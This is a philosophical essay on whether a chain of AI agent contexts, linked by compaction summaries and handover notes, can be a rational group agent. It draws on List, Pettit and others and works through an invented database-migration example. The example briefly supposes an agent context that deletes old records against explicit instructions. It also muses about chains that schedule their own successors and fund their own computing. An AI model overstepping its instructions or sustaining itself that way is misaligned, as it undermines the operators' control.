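# Whether a chain of AI agent contexts can be a rational group agent

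## Group agents, and AI work passed from context to context

A group agent is a group that itself has beliefs and goals and acts on them in a broadly rational way. The usual examples are courts, companies, political parties, churches and states. People say that a company intends to enter a market or that a court holds a contract void, and some philosophers think that groups really do have these intentions and beliefs. On their view, a group's procedure determines its attitudes. The procedure is the set of rules and practices that turn members' contributions into the group's attitudes and acts. The resulting attitudes may differ from those of the individual managers or judges. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a detailed version of this view in *Group Agency* (2011).

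Some AI systems raise a similar question. An AI agent is a language model that can act through software by opening files, running programs and reading the results before continuing. On a long task, it often works through a series of separate runs, each starting with only what earlier runs left in writing. Suppose the work still moves steadily towards one goal, and later decisions fit earlier ones, even though no single run lasts for the whole job. Does anything have that goal throughout? One candidate is the series itself, which outlasts each run roughly as a court outlasts any particular bench of judges. Whether it qualifies depends on how the runs connect and on List and Pettit's criteria for agency.

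### What a context is and why it ends

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a continuation. The model itself keeps nothing between requests, so the surrounding software continues a conversation by resending the accumulated text with the newest message at the end. A context is one bounded run of a language model, together with all the text the model can use during that run: the instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. The harness is the software that starts contexts, gives them tools and controls what text they receive.

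Every model has a limit on the number of tokens it can take in, called its context window. An agent fills that window much faster than a person chatting does, because every file it opens and every log it prints adds to the text. Developers also have a reason to stop well short of the limit. Anthropic's developer page *Compaction overview* says that response quality falls as a conversation grows, and recommends keeping the active context small. A context reset happens when one context ends and another starts without the full text of the first. The later context then depends on what the earlier one wrote down.

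### How the work goes on

The best-documented method is compaction, which replaces the text of a context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic offers it in two forms. In the automatic form, according to Anthropic, the system detects when the input passes a token threshold set by the developer. The model then summarises the conversation so far, the system stores the summary in a special block, and the model continues its response from the compacted text. On later requests the system drops every message before the block, so the successor context contains only a summary of the earlier work, written by the model that did it.

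In the other form, the developer's own code triggers compaction. In a worked example for programmers, Anthropic recommends this form for low thresholds (the automatic form needs at least 50,000 tokens), for custom instructions on what to summarise, and for work with natural breaks, such as a queue of support tickets where the code can compact after a set number. Both forms are still in beta, so the details may well change. AWS's *Compaction*, the corresponding page from Amazon's cloud service, lists them as independent mechanisms with version labels dated January and September 2026.

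OpenAI's *Compaction* guide shows much the same pattern. Its sample code for a long coding task sets the compaction threshold at 200,000 tokens, and developers can also compact when they choose with a separate call. But the item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next context is encrypted, and OpenAI calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Anyone can read a court's past rulings and complain that a new one contradicts them. The same complaint is much harder to make when the item is encrypted, because an outsider has to infer from behaviour what the later context took over.

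Text can also be removed without being summarized. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results, or old reasoning that the model wrote before answering, from the prompt before it reaches the model. This works well for tool results the agent no longer needs. It works less well when a result was the only reason for a decision still in force, because the decision then stays in the text without the reason for it.

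Notes and files are a second way to carry work from one context to the next. The harness gives the agent a place to write, where it keeps a progress log, a list of decisions, or the unfinished product itself. A later context opens these files when it starts or when it needs them. Notes can survive many resets word for word, whereas a summary may be summarized again at the next reset. But a note has no effect on a later context that never opens it.

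The harness can also start each new context from a written plan. A person or an early context divides the job into steps, and each new context receives the plan and the current files, but not the conversation that produced the plan. The new context may therefore have instructions for the next step but not the reasons for it, unless the plan's author included them.

These methods can be used in any combination. The handover record is all the written material one context leaves for later ones, including summaries, notes, plans, logs and files. A chain is a series of contexts that work on one task in turn, joined by a handover record. The context on duty is the one running and making decisions at a given time.

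### Three contexts and a firm's billing records

Suppose, as a running example, that a firm wants to move its billing records from an old database to a new one, and the job is too long for a single context. Context C1 studies the old database and moves the customer accounts. C2 moves the invoices. C3 moves the payments and checks the totals. C1 starts a single handover record, which C2 and C3 each read and extend. All three run the same model in the same harness. The firm's instructions are to move everything, leave every customer's balance as it was, and delete nothing from the old database until the new one has passed its checks.

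Suppose C1 notices that some invoices appear twice under one number. It checks the old system's manual, concludes that the second copy is a reissue that replaces the first, and adds a rule to the record to keep the later of any two invoices that share a number. C2 starts with that rule but without the manual. It later finds two invoices that share a number but show different amounts, and both have been paid. Without the rule, C2 might well conclude that these were two separate charges.

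C1 and C2 can reach different judgments even though they are the same model, mostly because they have read different things. C1 had the manual in its text, while C2 has a one-line rule and a strange pair of invoices. A model's judgment depends on its text, so different text can change the judgment even if the model stays the same.

Sampling can also make contexts disagree. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text and affects everything after it, so a small early difference can lead two runs to opposite conclusions. As an invented example, suppose that 70 per cent of a model's runs on a given text end in "reissue" and 30 per cent in "separate charge". Two runs on the same text will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. The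 chance that three runs don't all agree is 63 per cent. A developer can remove this randomness by making the software always take the most probable token, but the contexts will still have read different text.

So the contexts in a chain share dispositions but may reach different conclusions, a bit like judges who went to the same law school. The question of group agency has some importance because the contexts can disagree. If C1, C2 and C3 never could, it would hardly matter whether a judgment belonged to one of them or to the chain.

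### What List and Pettit require of an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent must have representational states, which amount to beliefs about the world, and motivational states, which amount to wishes or aims. It must also be able to act on its surroundings, guided by both. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

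Champagne (2014), in a critical review of the 2011 book, reports the third condition as a capacity to process the states and act on them. Processing matters for a chain because a file that lists beliefs and goals cannot draw inferences from them, notice when new evidence counts against one, or act. Only the context currently running can do these things, with whatever help the harness provides, so the handover record cannot be the agent by itself.

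On this account, a state is representational if its role is to depict the world, and motivational if its role is to move the agent to act. Champagne finds these definitions unhelpful, and they are certainly thin, but they do establish that the state need not be in a brain. The entry "all 4,112 customer accounts moved" could be a belief of the chain, and the instruction to leave balances unchanged could be one of its goals, provided they play those roles. The entry functions as a belief if C2 relies on it and goes straight to the invoices, but not if no later context ever reads it.

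List and Pettit also ask for some rationality, which they assess along three lines. Champagne gives them as attitude to fact, attitude to attitude, and attitude to action. Each has an obvious way of going wrong in the billing job:

- **Attitude to fact.** The record has all 4,112 accounts as moved, the new database holds 4,090, and the chain goes on as if nothing were missing after a context has seen the count.
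- **Attitude to attitude.** The record contains the rule that a later invoice replaces an earlier one with the same number, and also the assumption that every invoice is a separate charge.
- **Attitude to action.** The instruction to delete nothing before the checks is still in force, and C3 deletes the old invoices to save space.

The better the match along each line, the more rational the group, but List and Pettit require only "a modicum of rationality". A single wrong entry would not disqualify the chain, just as one bad ruling does not disqualify a court. A group that can also notice and reduce its own mismatches is, in their terms, reasoning as well as rational. Champagne gives the example of a group that votes again after its members learn that their first votes were jointly inconsistent. The closest equivalent in the billing job would be a context that checks the record for contradictions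 and resolves them before it moves another invoice.

In List and Pettit's account, deliberation ends in yes-or-no attitudes, with no degrees of belief at the level of the group. This fits chains better than one might expect. A language model's leanings come in degrees, as the 70 and 30 per cent above illustrate, but C1 records a rule without any degree of confidence. Unless C1 also writes down how sure it was, C2 cannot tell whether C1 would have reached the rule in nearly every run or in barely more than half of them. The handover then turns a leaning into a yes-or-no judgement, much as a majority vote does.

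These conditions do not require consciousness or moral understanding. List applies them to non-human animals and robots as well as organised groups, and he treats moral agency as a further and more demanding matter. A chain that met the conditions would count as an agent with beliefs and goals, but it would not follow that the chain feels anything or deserves blame.

### Rational unity

The standards above could in principle apply to a single moment, but much about a chain depends on what happens across time. An older formulation by Pettit, from his 2003 chapter *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, is more useful here. He holds that a system counts as an intentional subject (roughly, a thing with beliefs and intentions) only if it keeps its attitudes over time and forms, drops and acts on them in a rationally permissible way. He calls this rational unity. In this report, the term means a system's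 tendency to form, keep, revise and act on its attitudes as reason requires, both at one time and over time.

Pettit illustrates this with three cases. If the system believes that *p* and meets evidence that not-*p*, it must tend to give up the belief. If it believes that *p* and learns that *p* implies *q*, it must come to believe *q* or give up one of the other two beliefs. If it desires that *p*, believes that doing X would bring *p* about, and believes that other things are equal, it must tend to do X. These cases correspond almost one for one to the three later standards. The requirements apply only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions, so a system doesn't have to be perfectly rational to have a mind.

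The group itself has to be rationally unified, and having rational members does not guarantee this. Pettit considers accounts on which people share an intention when each intends that they act together, each is aware of the others' intentions, each is aware of that awareness, and so on. He grants that such awareness may give a basis for ascribing attitudes to the group, but denies that it gives any basis for expecting those attitudes to be consistent. The members might all accept a convention that the group's view is whatever most of them currently vote for, and those votes can contradict each other over time. The group must therefore also impose consistency on its own judgments. In the billing case, C1, C2 and C3 could each reason well about what is in front of them while the chain as a whole treated the same kind of invoice in two different ways.

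Imposing consistency has a price, which is that the group may end up with a view that none of its members holds. Pettit gives the case of three worker-owners who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right if the danger is serious, the safety measure is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them rejects exactly one of these points, a different one in each case, and so each opposes the sacrifice. Yet each point has two votes out of three. If the group takes its view on each point by majority and lets the conclusion follow, it decides in favour of a sacrifice that every member opposes. (The choice between following the members' views on each question and keeping the group's own views consistent is what Pettit calls the discursive dilemma.)

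The same goes for intentions. Once the members have voted on the three points, the chairperson can announce that the group intends to forgo the rise, though no individual intends it yet. The members form their own intentions afterwards, because the group can act only through them. Pettit treats these individual intentions as effects of the group's intention rather than as parts of it.

The group has no mind separate from the workers. Pettit accepts that anyone who duplicated the members' judgments, together with their readiness to follow the procedure, would duplicate the group's judgments too. Philosophers say that the group's attitudes supervene on what goes on among its members, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot change unless something changes among the members. But as List puts the formal result, a group's attitude to a proposition is not in general a function of its members'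 attitudes to that same proposition. To work out what the group thinks about the sacrifice, one has to know what the members think about danger, safety and pay, and how the procedure combines their answers.

A chain could produce something similar without any vote. C1, which has never looked at a certain customer's account, records the rule about invoices that share a number. C2 moves that customer's invoices and records that two of them share a number. Together, these entries imply that the customer owes only the later amount. Neither C1 nor C2 drew that conclusion, and C3 might have drawn the opposite one from the raw invoices alone. If C3 applies the rule, it does so because the conclusion follows from what the chain has already accepted. This is perhaps less dramatic than the workers' case, since C3 presumably comes to accept the conclusion as it applies it. But as in Pettit's account,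 the commitment comes first and the individual's acceptance is its effect.

A chain is worse off than a committee, however, because it cannot rely on earlier members to remember what they learned. Pettit concedes that a group has no perception or memory of its own and relies on what its members perceive and remember. A judge who remembers last year's case can object when a colleague misreads the ruling. But by the time C3 starts, C1 has ended, and no context in the chain remembers the manual. Any unity the chain has over time must therefore depend on the handover record or on files that a later context can reopen.

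### What List compared

List's 2021 paper compares a whole organisation, such as a firm or a state, with a whole AI system, such as a driverless car or a trading program, rather than with a chain of AI contexts. He argues that both are distinct from individual human beings and can have goals and act on them with real consequences. Most of the paper concerns what follows for responsibility, rights and regulation, such as whether anyone is fully to blame when an autonomous system causes harm even though its makers and operators took due care.

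List argues that if the best explanations of what an organisation does cannot avoid treating it as an agent, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it is one, though not everyone accepts the inference. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one makes nothing they do clearer. Workers on strike do act together, but List still attributes the agency to the individuals. By the same test, three runs of one model are not a group agent just because they have the same weights or cooperate. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a similar approach to machines, asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives.

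At one point List goes beyond analogy and treats a group agent as a special case of an AI system, with people and their rules as its hardware. He argues that agency can run on biological hardware in people and animals, electronic hardware in robots, and social hardware in organisations. He also mentions that both kinds of system combine inputs from different sources, need to be rational as wholes, and must revise their beliefs as information comes in. These similarities matter most for a chain, and he leaves them for further investigation.

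The comparison here is therefore different from his. It likens each context to a member of an organisation and the chain of contexts to the organisation itself. The argument takes its conditions for agency from the philosophical literature and its facts about resets and summaries from what developers have written.

A chain also brings back a difficulty that List could set aside for AI systems, which is that claims about a group's attitudes may really be claims about its members. He points out that an AI system's attitudes do not supervene on those of its designers or operators. People create and influence the system, but its attitudes are not made up of theirs, so there is little temptation to treat claims about it as claims about them. The temptation is strong with a firm, which does consist of its people, and List relies on the formal results about voting to resist it. A chain resembles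 a firm here because its judgments come from what its contexts write. A sceptic can say that "the chain believes the later invoice counts" only reports what the current context thinks. For the workers, the answer was that their procedure could commit the group to a view none of them held. The corresponding answer for the billing job needs a procedure that can hold C3 to the invoice rule even where C3, judging afresh, would have treated the two invoices as separate charges.

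## Naming the members, the procedure and the boundaries

Suppose C1 believes that the later of two invoices replaces the earlier one, and C2 believes that the two are separate charges. Hedden (2019) points out in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* that a single agent is irrational if it believes both P and not-P, but two agents can disagree about P without any irrationality. So the disagreement between C1 and C2 is irrational only if they belong to a single agent that holds both beliefs.

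Any test of a chain therefore depends on how the chain is defined. If the definition can be changed afterwards, a defender will leave out the context that disagreed, and a critic will add another context that disagreed. The only protection is to write down the members, the procedure and the boundaries before looking at how the billing job went.

### Rival units

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several units that could each count as the AI: an instance, a set of weights, a persona, a collective and a lineage. Each applies in some way to the billing job. C1 by itself is an instance. The weights are the model's numbers, set in training, and C1, C2 and C3 share them with every other customer's work on the same model. The weights can't hold the invoice rule, because C1 worked it out on the job and wrote it in the record, and the weights never changed.

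A persona is the character that a model's instructions set up, such as a careful database engineer called Sam. Personas are easy to lose. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent called Paul whose harness supplied the persona text only on the first turn, though the conversation history continued. Paul was gone by the second turn if the unit is the persona, but was still there if the unit is whatever the history connects.

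A collective would be all the contexts working for the firm, including any that run side by side. In a lineage, each member descends from the one before. The chain is in a way both, but "lineage" is the more useful description because C3 starts from what C2 left. Successive releases of a model also form a lineage, but a separate one with no particular connection to the firm's invoices.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, instead counts AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This resembles List and Pettit's approach, and it may well be the right rule for a court deciding whom to hold liable. But it is a poor way to pick a candidate for testing, because if contexts are included based on coherence, the candidate will be coherent and can't fail the test. The candidate needs a boundary that can be found without knowing what the contexts concluded.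 For a chain, the obvious boundary is set by which contexts received which others' records.

### Members

The harness runs C1 as a series of model calls, resending the growing text to the model after every step, such as opening a file. C1 might contain hundreds of these calls. Some harnesses also rebuild part of the text for each call. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, the harness assembles a fixed description of the agent's role and style, an index of what it remembers from earlier sessions, and instructions for the current workspace each time. So one could treat each call as a member and C1 as a small group.

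Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, gives a reason to prefer something longer than a single call. Dietz asks whether the temporal parts of a person, such as "me-in-my-twenties", could be agents with their own reasons for action. Deliberation takes time, so if an agent must last through at least one stretch of deliberation, a momentary slice of a person is too brief to be an agent. A call that only opens the next page of the manual also seems too brief. C1 reaches its conclusion about reissued invoices over many calls, and no single call has to contain it.

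This isn't decisive, because a single call can contain pages of reasoning. A stronger reason to choose contexts is that the serious loss of information happens between them. C1's later calls still have the manual in their text, while C2 has only the one-line rule. The boundary is less clear if the harness clears old tool results mid-run, since C1 may then lose the manual before it ends. But a tester can still see when a context began and what text it began with.

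It is harder to decide whether people count as members. Suppose an accountant at the firm reads the record every evening and corrects it. On Monday she deletes the invoice rule, and on Tuesday she puts it back with an exception for invoices that customers have already paid. C3 then behaves consistently, but much of the consistency is her work. If the candidate includes only the contexts, someone outside it is keeping its record in order. If it also includes her, it is a mixed group of one person and several contexts, and a good result would show that this whole group is orderly.

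A group can in principle include both people and AI contexts, and many firms already work like that, but it is important to decide beforehand who is a member. A reasonable rule is to count people as members if they regularly decide what stays in the record, but not if they only give instructions or answer questions, as a client does with a law firm. For the billing job, it is simplest to keep people out of the chain, so that staff can add signed instructions but can't silently rewrite an entry.

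### Procedure

The procedure has to turn what single contexts write into what the chain accepts. In the billing job four things do this together:

- The harness decides when a context ends and what text the next one gets.
- The compaction rule decides what a summary keeps. An instruction to preserve "decisions and their reasons" would have saved C1's point about the manual, and an instruction to preserve "current status" probably would not.
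- The record holds the entries themselves, in some format that later contexts can find their way around.
- The model has a trained readiness to follow notes that an earlier context left.

The procedure includes the model's readiness to respect earlier decisions, which is easy to overlook because it isn't in the code. The harness can show C3 the invoice rule and instruct it to respect earlier decisions, but C3 can still ignore both. This readiness belongs to the members as well as to the procedure. Similarly, a judge's respect for precedent is a habit of the judge, but it is also part of how the court reaches its rulings, because precedents would settle nothing if no judge respected them.

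Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, draw the agent's boundary differently. They are engineers who want a personal agent to survive a change of model or server, so they separate what must last from what can be replaced. The lasting part is P = (I, M, B), where I is an identity description, M is a memory, and B is a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the host machine can be replaced. When only the runtime changes, I and B must stay at the same version, while M may grow but must be traceably derived from the earlier memory. Zhao and Zhao say they use "identity" in a functional sense and make no claim about personhood.

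In one of Zhao and Zhao's tests, run under supervision, work passed from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to another system called Muse and back. Five such round trips succeeded on the first attempt after a qualifying run, and so did five comparison runs that stayed on one system. They take this as evidence of mechanical continuity, meaning that identity, memory and pending tasks arrive intact and under the right authority. They do not claim that the agent behaves the same way afterwards.

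That difference matters a great deal for group agency. Suppose the firm switches to a new model between C2 and C3, and the new model treats inherited notes as suggestions. Every file arrives intact, but the new model doesn't treat the invoice rule as binding. Under Zhao and Zhao's scheme, the same agent has moved to a new runtime, since I and M are unchanged and the prompts are the same, which leaves B unchanged too. But the chain's procedure has changed, so we can infer little about the new model from any evidence that the chain kept to its earlier judgments under the old one. The chain can continue through this change, as a court does when it adopts new rules of evidence, but a tester should treat the results before and after the switch separately.

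### Where a chain starts and stops

The billing chain starts when the firm sets the task and C1 opens the record. It ends when the new database passes its checks and the firm accepts it, or when the firm cancels the job. It also ends if a new context starts the same task without the record. That context inherits nothing from C1 and C2, so it is the first member of a new chain.

It is less clear whether a crash in the middle of C2 ends that context. Zhao and Zhao distinguish restarts, which recreate a process in the same environment, from resumptions, which reopen a session or a queued task, and migrations, which replace the model, the harness, the host or the chat service. All of these preserve continuity if the system reloads the same lasting state, though a migration must also pass the checks. If the harness reloads C2's full text after the crash, C2 continues. If the harness can recover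 only the record, a new context begins and the chain gains an unplanned member.

It is difficult to say which context speaks for the chain when the harness copies a record to more than one successor. Suppose C3a and C3b both receive C2's record and start on the payments, having read exactly the same material. C3a follows the invoice rule and credits the customer's second payment as an overpayment, while C3b decides that the rule was a mistake and treats the two invoices as separate charges.

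*How to Count AIs* raises the same puzzle about copies in general, and notes that one could copy the weights, the weights with the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far. In the billing job, the puzzle arises when the record is copied, because the record is what makes a context C2's successor. Copying the weights doesn't raise it, since the provider does that for every customer.

Zhao and Zhao point out that a name or identifier can't distinguish two copies that both carry it. Their design therefore lets at most one cooperating copy have authority to continue. Before a transfer, the old copy stops taking new work and the system advances a number that marks the current holder of authority. Software that follows the scheme then rejects anything that arrives under an old number. However, a copy that has its own passwords and runs outside the scheme can still act as if it had authority.

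The same rule can apply to a chain. If C3a has authority to write to the record and the new database, C3a continues the original chain, and C3b starts another that shares its history up to the copy. Their disagreement is then between two chains, not a contradiction within one. This rule is a convention, since C3b descends from C1 and C2 as much as C3a does, and the firm could have given C3b the authority instead. Groups of people rely on such conventions too. When a political party splits, both halves may have the same founders and programme, and a rule is needed to decide which half keeps the name and the bank account.

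A chain can also fork without splitting. The harness might start C3a and C3b on purpose, have each process half the payments, and merge their entries afterwards. Both are then members of one chain that temporarily has two contexts running at once, and if they classify the same kind of invoice differently, the chain itself is inconsistent. So the specification has to cover whether the results go back into a common record.

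### Whether C1 and C3 need a shared intention

People who act together usually have some shared intention, and it seems hard for a chain to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes Michael Bratman's influential account, which builds a shared intention from the intentions of individuals. Each participant intends that *we* do the thing, and that the participants' more detailed plans fit together. If you plan to paint the house green all over and I plan to paint it purple all over, we do not yet share an intention to paint it. Finally, each intends to follow the others' intentions and plans as well as their own, and to do so because the others have them.

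Accounts of this kind commonly also require mutual awareness, as does the version Pettit considers. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller require each member of the group to believe that the members mutually believe that the conditions for success hold.

C3 can do its side of this by reading C1's plan and acting because of it. But C1 cannot act because of C3's plan, since C3 had no plan when C1 was running. C1 can expect a successor, write for it, and intend that the successor's plans fit with its own. It can't know what C3 will intend, or adjust if C3 does something different.

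Margaret Gilbert's account would be even harder to satisfy. She requires each participant to openly express readiness to be jointly committed, and everyone must then agree to any significant change to the intention. Because C1 has ended and can't agree to anything, a chain that met Gilbert's condition could never properly make such a change after its first reset.

One reply is that influence in one direction is normal whenever a single person carries out a long project. Dietz imagines a machine that would reverse climate change if you pressed one button on your twentieth birthday and another on your thirtieth. Pressing only one would make things worse than before. You have a bad memory and a weak will, and at twenty you can't consult your thirty-year-old self, but you can make sure of the second press by leaving yourself a reminder. Dietz thinks it plausible that you ought to press both buttons,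 even though you need an outside aid to connect the two presses.

C1 might face a smaller problem with the same structure. Suppose the best result is for C1 and C2 to renumber every duplicated invoice, the second best is for neither to renumber any, and the worst is for only one of them to do it. C1 should start renumbering only if it can get C2 to finish, and a clear note may be enough. The example shows that cooperation doesn't always require mutual awareness. But I don't think C1 and C3 share an intention in Bratman's sense, and the example doesn't show that they do. The twenty-year-old and the thirty-year-old are parts of one person, whereas no one has yet established that C1 and C3 are unified in that way.

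List and Pettit do not make joint intention a condition of group agency, so a chain of contexts could qualify without it. They think that most group agents made of people arise through joint intention, but that a group agent can form without it in some circumstances. This is because their conditions concern whether the group has beliefs and aims and acts on them with some rationality, not how its members came to cooperate.

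People, too, can be part of a group agent without joining in a shared activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a physics student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. If the country is an agent with that aim, the student is part of it, yet the student may care only about a career and a mortgage. A context that moves payments because it was instructed to is in much the same position. The same entry reports Brian Epstein's suggestion that some group actions depend on someone outside the group, such as an officer who must convene a meeting before the members can act. The harness that starts C3 has a similar role, so its being outside the chain is not by itself an objection to treating the chain as a group agent.

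### Whether a chain keeps itself going

A more awkward objection concerns the harness's role in keeping the chain alive. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, argues that a group agent must first be an individual, distinct from its surroundings whether or not an observer draws a line around it. The account comes from enactivism, an approach that understands agents through the way living things maintain themselves. It has two parts:

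- **Operational closure.** The processes that make up the system produce and sustain one another. If A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A, then ABC is closed.
- **Precariousness.** Each process would stop or run down without the support of the others. A crystal is closed in the required sense, but once it has formed it just persists, so it is not precarious.

A system may depend on things outside it. A plant needs the sun but does nothing to sustain it, so the sun enables the plant without being part of it. Businesses need customers in the same way.

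Lewis-Martin illustrates the test with John and Jane, who agree to paint their house together. If John is injured, Jane can carry on, so her painting doesn't depend on his and the pair are not a group agent. In a second example, they run a painting company in which John finds the jobs and Jane paints. The business fails if either role goes unfilled, but either person can be replaced. The company could be a group agent, with John and Jane as its current position-holders.

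On Lewis-Martin's account, the harness lies outside the individual, even though its rules are part of the procedure by which the chain forms judgments. The harness starts the next context whether or not the last one wrote anything useful, and the contexts do nothing to keep it running. In this respect it seems similar to the sun, which organisms depend on but do not sustain. I don't think it is a contradiction for the harness to supply the rules from outside. A statute can set a court's procedure without being one of its judges, and the legislature that passed the statute is not part of the court.

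Only judging and recording remain inside the boundary. They support each other in a kind of loop, because entries guide a later context's judgments, and those judgments become further entries. The contexts form a line, so C3 does nothing to sustain C1. This matters less than it first appears, because Lewis-Martin counts universities as group agents on the grounds that their continuing functions depend on each other, even though a university's present staff do nothing to sustain its retired staff.

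Precariousness is the difficult condition for the chain. If someone deletes the record after C2, the harness will still start C3, which will read the firm's instructions, inspect both databases and get to work. A defender can answer that C3 is then no longer continuing *this* migration, and might copy some customers' accounts twice. This answer has some force, because Lewis-Martin accepts as a group agent a line of people who link up on a beach to save a swimmer. Each of them could stand in the sea alone, but their activity as rescuers depends on the others. Whether the chain is precarious then depends on how we describe C3's activity, as "running" or as "carrying on from C2", and I see no neutral way to choose.

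I think an ordinary chain meets the test only weakly. The billing chain, for example, persists because the firm keeps paying for it. A chain would meet the test much better if its contexts scheduled their own successors, repaired the harness and earned the money for the next month's computing, though such a chain may not be desirable.

How much this counts against the chain depends on which theory one starts from. List and Pettit deny that the rescuers on the beach are a group agent, because the rescuers lack a single system of belief and desire. Lewis-Martin thinks a system can be an agent without beliefs or desires, so long as it is an individual that acts on its surroundings towards some goal. So his account admits groups that List and Pettit exclude, and a group that does badly on his test may still pass theirs. Someone who accepts List and Pettit's conditions can still find it useful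 to know whether the chain maintains itself, without making this a requirement for agency.

### Many agents, and a reason to choose one

It may be a mistake to look for one correct boundary. Hedden considers puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether there is one agent at a given time or several. After rejecting various criteria for settling them, Hedden proposes that there are vastly more agents than we thought, and compares this to the metaphysical view that any collection of things, however scattered, makes up a further object. On that view, we ignore most of these objects because we have no use for them. Similarly, our purposes in calling things rational or irrational determine which agents it makes sense to attend to.

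Pluralism suits the forked chain rather well. While C3a and C3b are both running, a pluralist can recognise C3a, C3b and perhaps the pair as agents. A programmer who wants to know why C3b abandoned the invoice rule attends to C3b. For a customer who wants to know what she owes, the useful unit is the one that has to give a single answer. If both contexts post to her account, she can reasonably complain that the firm's system contradicts itself, even if neither context contradicted itself.

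Hedden discusses identity at a time, and most of the billing job happens across time, so applying this to C1 and C3 is an extension. Pluralism lets us study the chain without denying that C2 is an agent too, and without claiming that no other grouping deserves study. Our purposes, such as the firm's interest in a consistent ledger, can direct our attention to the chain, but they can't give it beliefs, make it act on its record, or make it give up a belief when the evidence turns against that belief.

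### The billing chain, specified

The firm's purpose is to have a correct set of balances at the end of the whole job, so the whole chain is the natural candidate. The choices above give the following specification.

| Item | Choice for the billing chain |
|---|---|
| Members | C1, C2 and C3, each taken as a whole context. No single model calls, and no people. |
| Procedure | The harness's rules for ending and starting contexts, the compaction rule, the shared record, and the model's trained readiness to follow it. |
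| Outside the chain | The firm's staff, the model's provider, the old manual, both databases, and the machines that run the harness. |
| Start | The firm sets the task and C1 opens the record. |
| End | The new database passes its checks and the firm accepts it, or the firm cancels the job. A context that starts without the record belongs to a new chain. |
| Crash | If the harness restores a context's full text, that context continues. If it restores only the record, a new member begins. |
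| Change of model | The chain continues under a changed procedure, and testers keep the earlier and later results apart. |
| Two successors | The one with authority to write to the record continues the chain, and the other starts a new one. If both write to the common record, both are members. |
| Edits by staff | Signed entries count as instructions or evidence from outside. Testers set aside any judgment that depends on an unsigned edit. |

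Under this specification, C1 and C2 are members of the same chain, so the chain has to resolve their disagreement about the invoices. If C2 records that the two invoices are separate charges but leaves C1's rule in place, C3 will inherit both.

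## Checking that judgments by different contexts are consistent

The clash over the invoices is fairly easy to catch because any context that reads C1's rule and C2's entry together can see it. Other contradictions are harder to find because they involve at least three entries, any two of which are consistent. A context that compared a new entry with the old ones one at a time would miss these. Courts and political parties can also reach contradictory judgments of this kind, even when every member reasons well.

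### The court and the party

Pettit starts from a paradox that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in court decisions. For example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if their negligence caused the injury and they owed the injured person a duty of care.

| | Cause of harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
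|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a mistake in logic, but the defendant wins if they vote only on liability and loses if they vote on cause and duty and let those answers decide liability. A and C form a majority for cause, B and C form a majority for duty, and only C accepts both.

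This is the discursive dilemma, which the three worker-owners also faced. If the court follows the majority of its members on every question, its judgments may be inconsistent. To avoid this, it could overrule the vote on liability, or it could keep "not liable" and drop one of the premises. The legal literature sets aside the second option, but it matters for a chain.

Pettit also gives a diachronic version of the problem, in which the questions come up at different times, so it can arise in a chain even though the contexts never vote together. Suppose a political party decides by majority in March not to raise taxes, and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things. One member opposes the tax rise, wants more for defence and would cut the rest. Another opposes the tax rise, would cut defence and wants more for the rest. The third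 wants all three increases. Each member's views are consistent, and nobody changes their mind. But if the party decides by majority again in September, it will have promised both spending increases without the taxes to pay for them.

Some groups avoid the dilemma at any single meeting because their members agree on what to do but not on why, so they have no shared premises to vote on. This doesn't help for long, because earlier decisions become premises for later ones.

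### Why the past has to count

Pettit argues that any group with a common purpose will face the party's problem. To pursue its purpose, the group has to judge what its opportunities are and which available means are best. These judgments accumulate, and sooner or later only one answer to some new question will be consistent with them. The members may not like that answer. If they give a different one and the group tolerates the contradiction, the actions it bases on those judgments can't all advance the same purpose. The group will also look as if it has no real purpose, and will lose its hold on members and the respect of outsiders. So it has to make its own judgments consistent with each other, instead of relying on each member to be consistent. Pettit calls this collectivizing reason.

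The argument so far leaves open whether the old judgment or the new one should give way. The party could keep its September vote and drop the tax pledge. Pettit accepts that groups may occasionally do this, or even leave an inconsistency unresolved. But a party that dropped an old commitment every time it became inconvenient would be a "laughing-stock", because nobody could predict its conduct from what it had announced. A group must therefore uphold its past judgments often enough for people to rely on them.

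Much of this applies to the billing job. If C2 plans for a Friday finish and C3 refuses the equipment that a Friday finish requires, one of them is wasting its effort. The point about reputation is weaker, since a chain has no voters and C1 can't resign in disgust. The firm could cancel the job, which is perhaps the nearest equivalent. There is a better reason for a chain not to revise the past automatically, which is that C1's entries would then guide nothing, and so could not count as beliefs of the chain. (The argument also assumes that a group gets feedback about what it has already accepted, which a committee can arrange more easily than a chain can.)

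Pettit contrasts the party with the general public. Opinion polls may find that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else, but we don't call the public hypocritical, because we don't expect it to reconcile its answers. A chain whose contexts each write down their own opinion would be like the public, even if all the opinions were in one file.

### Priority to the past

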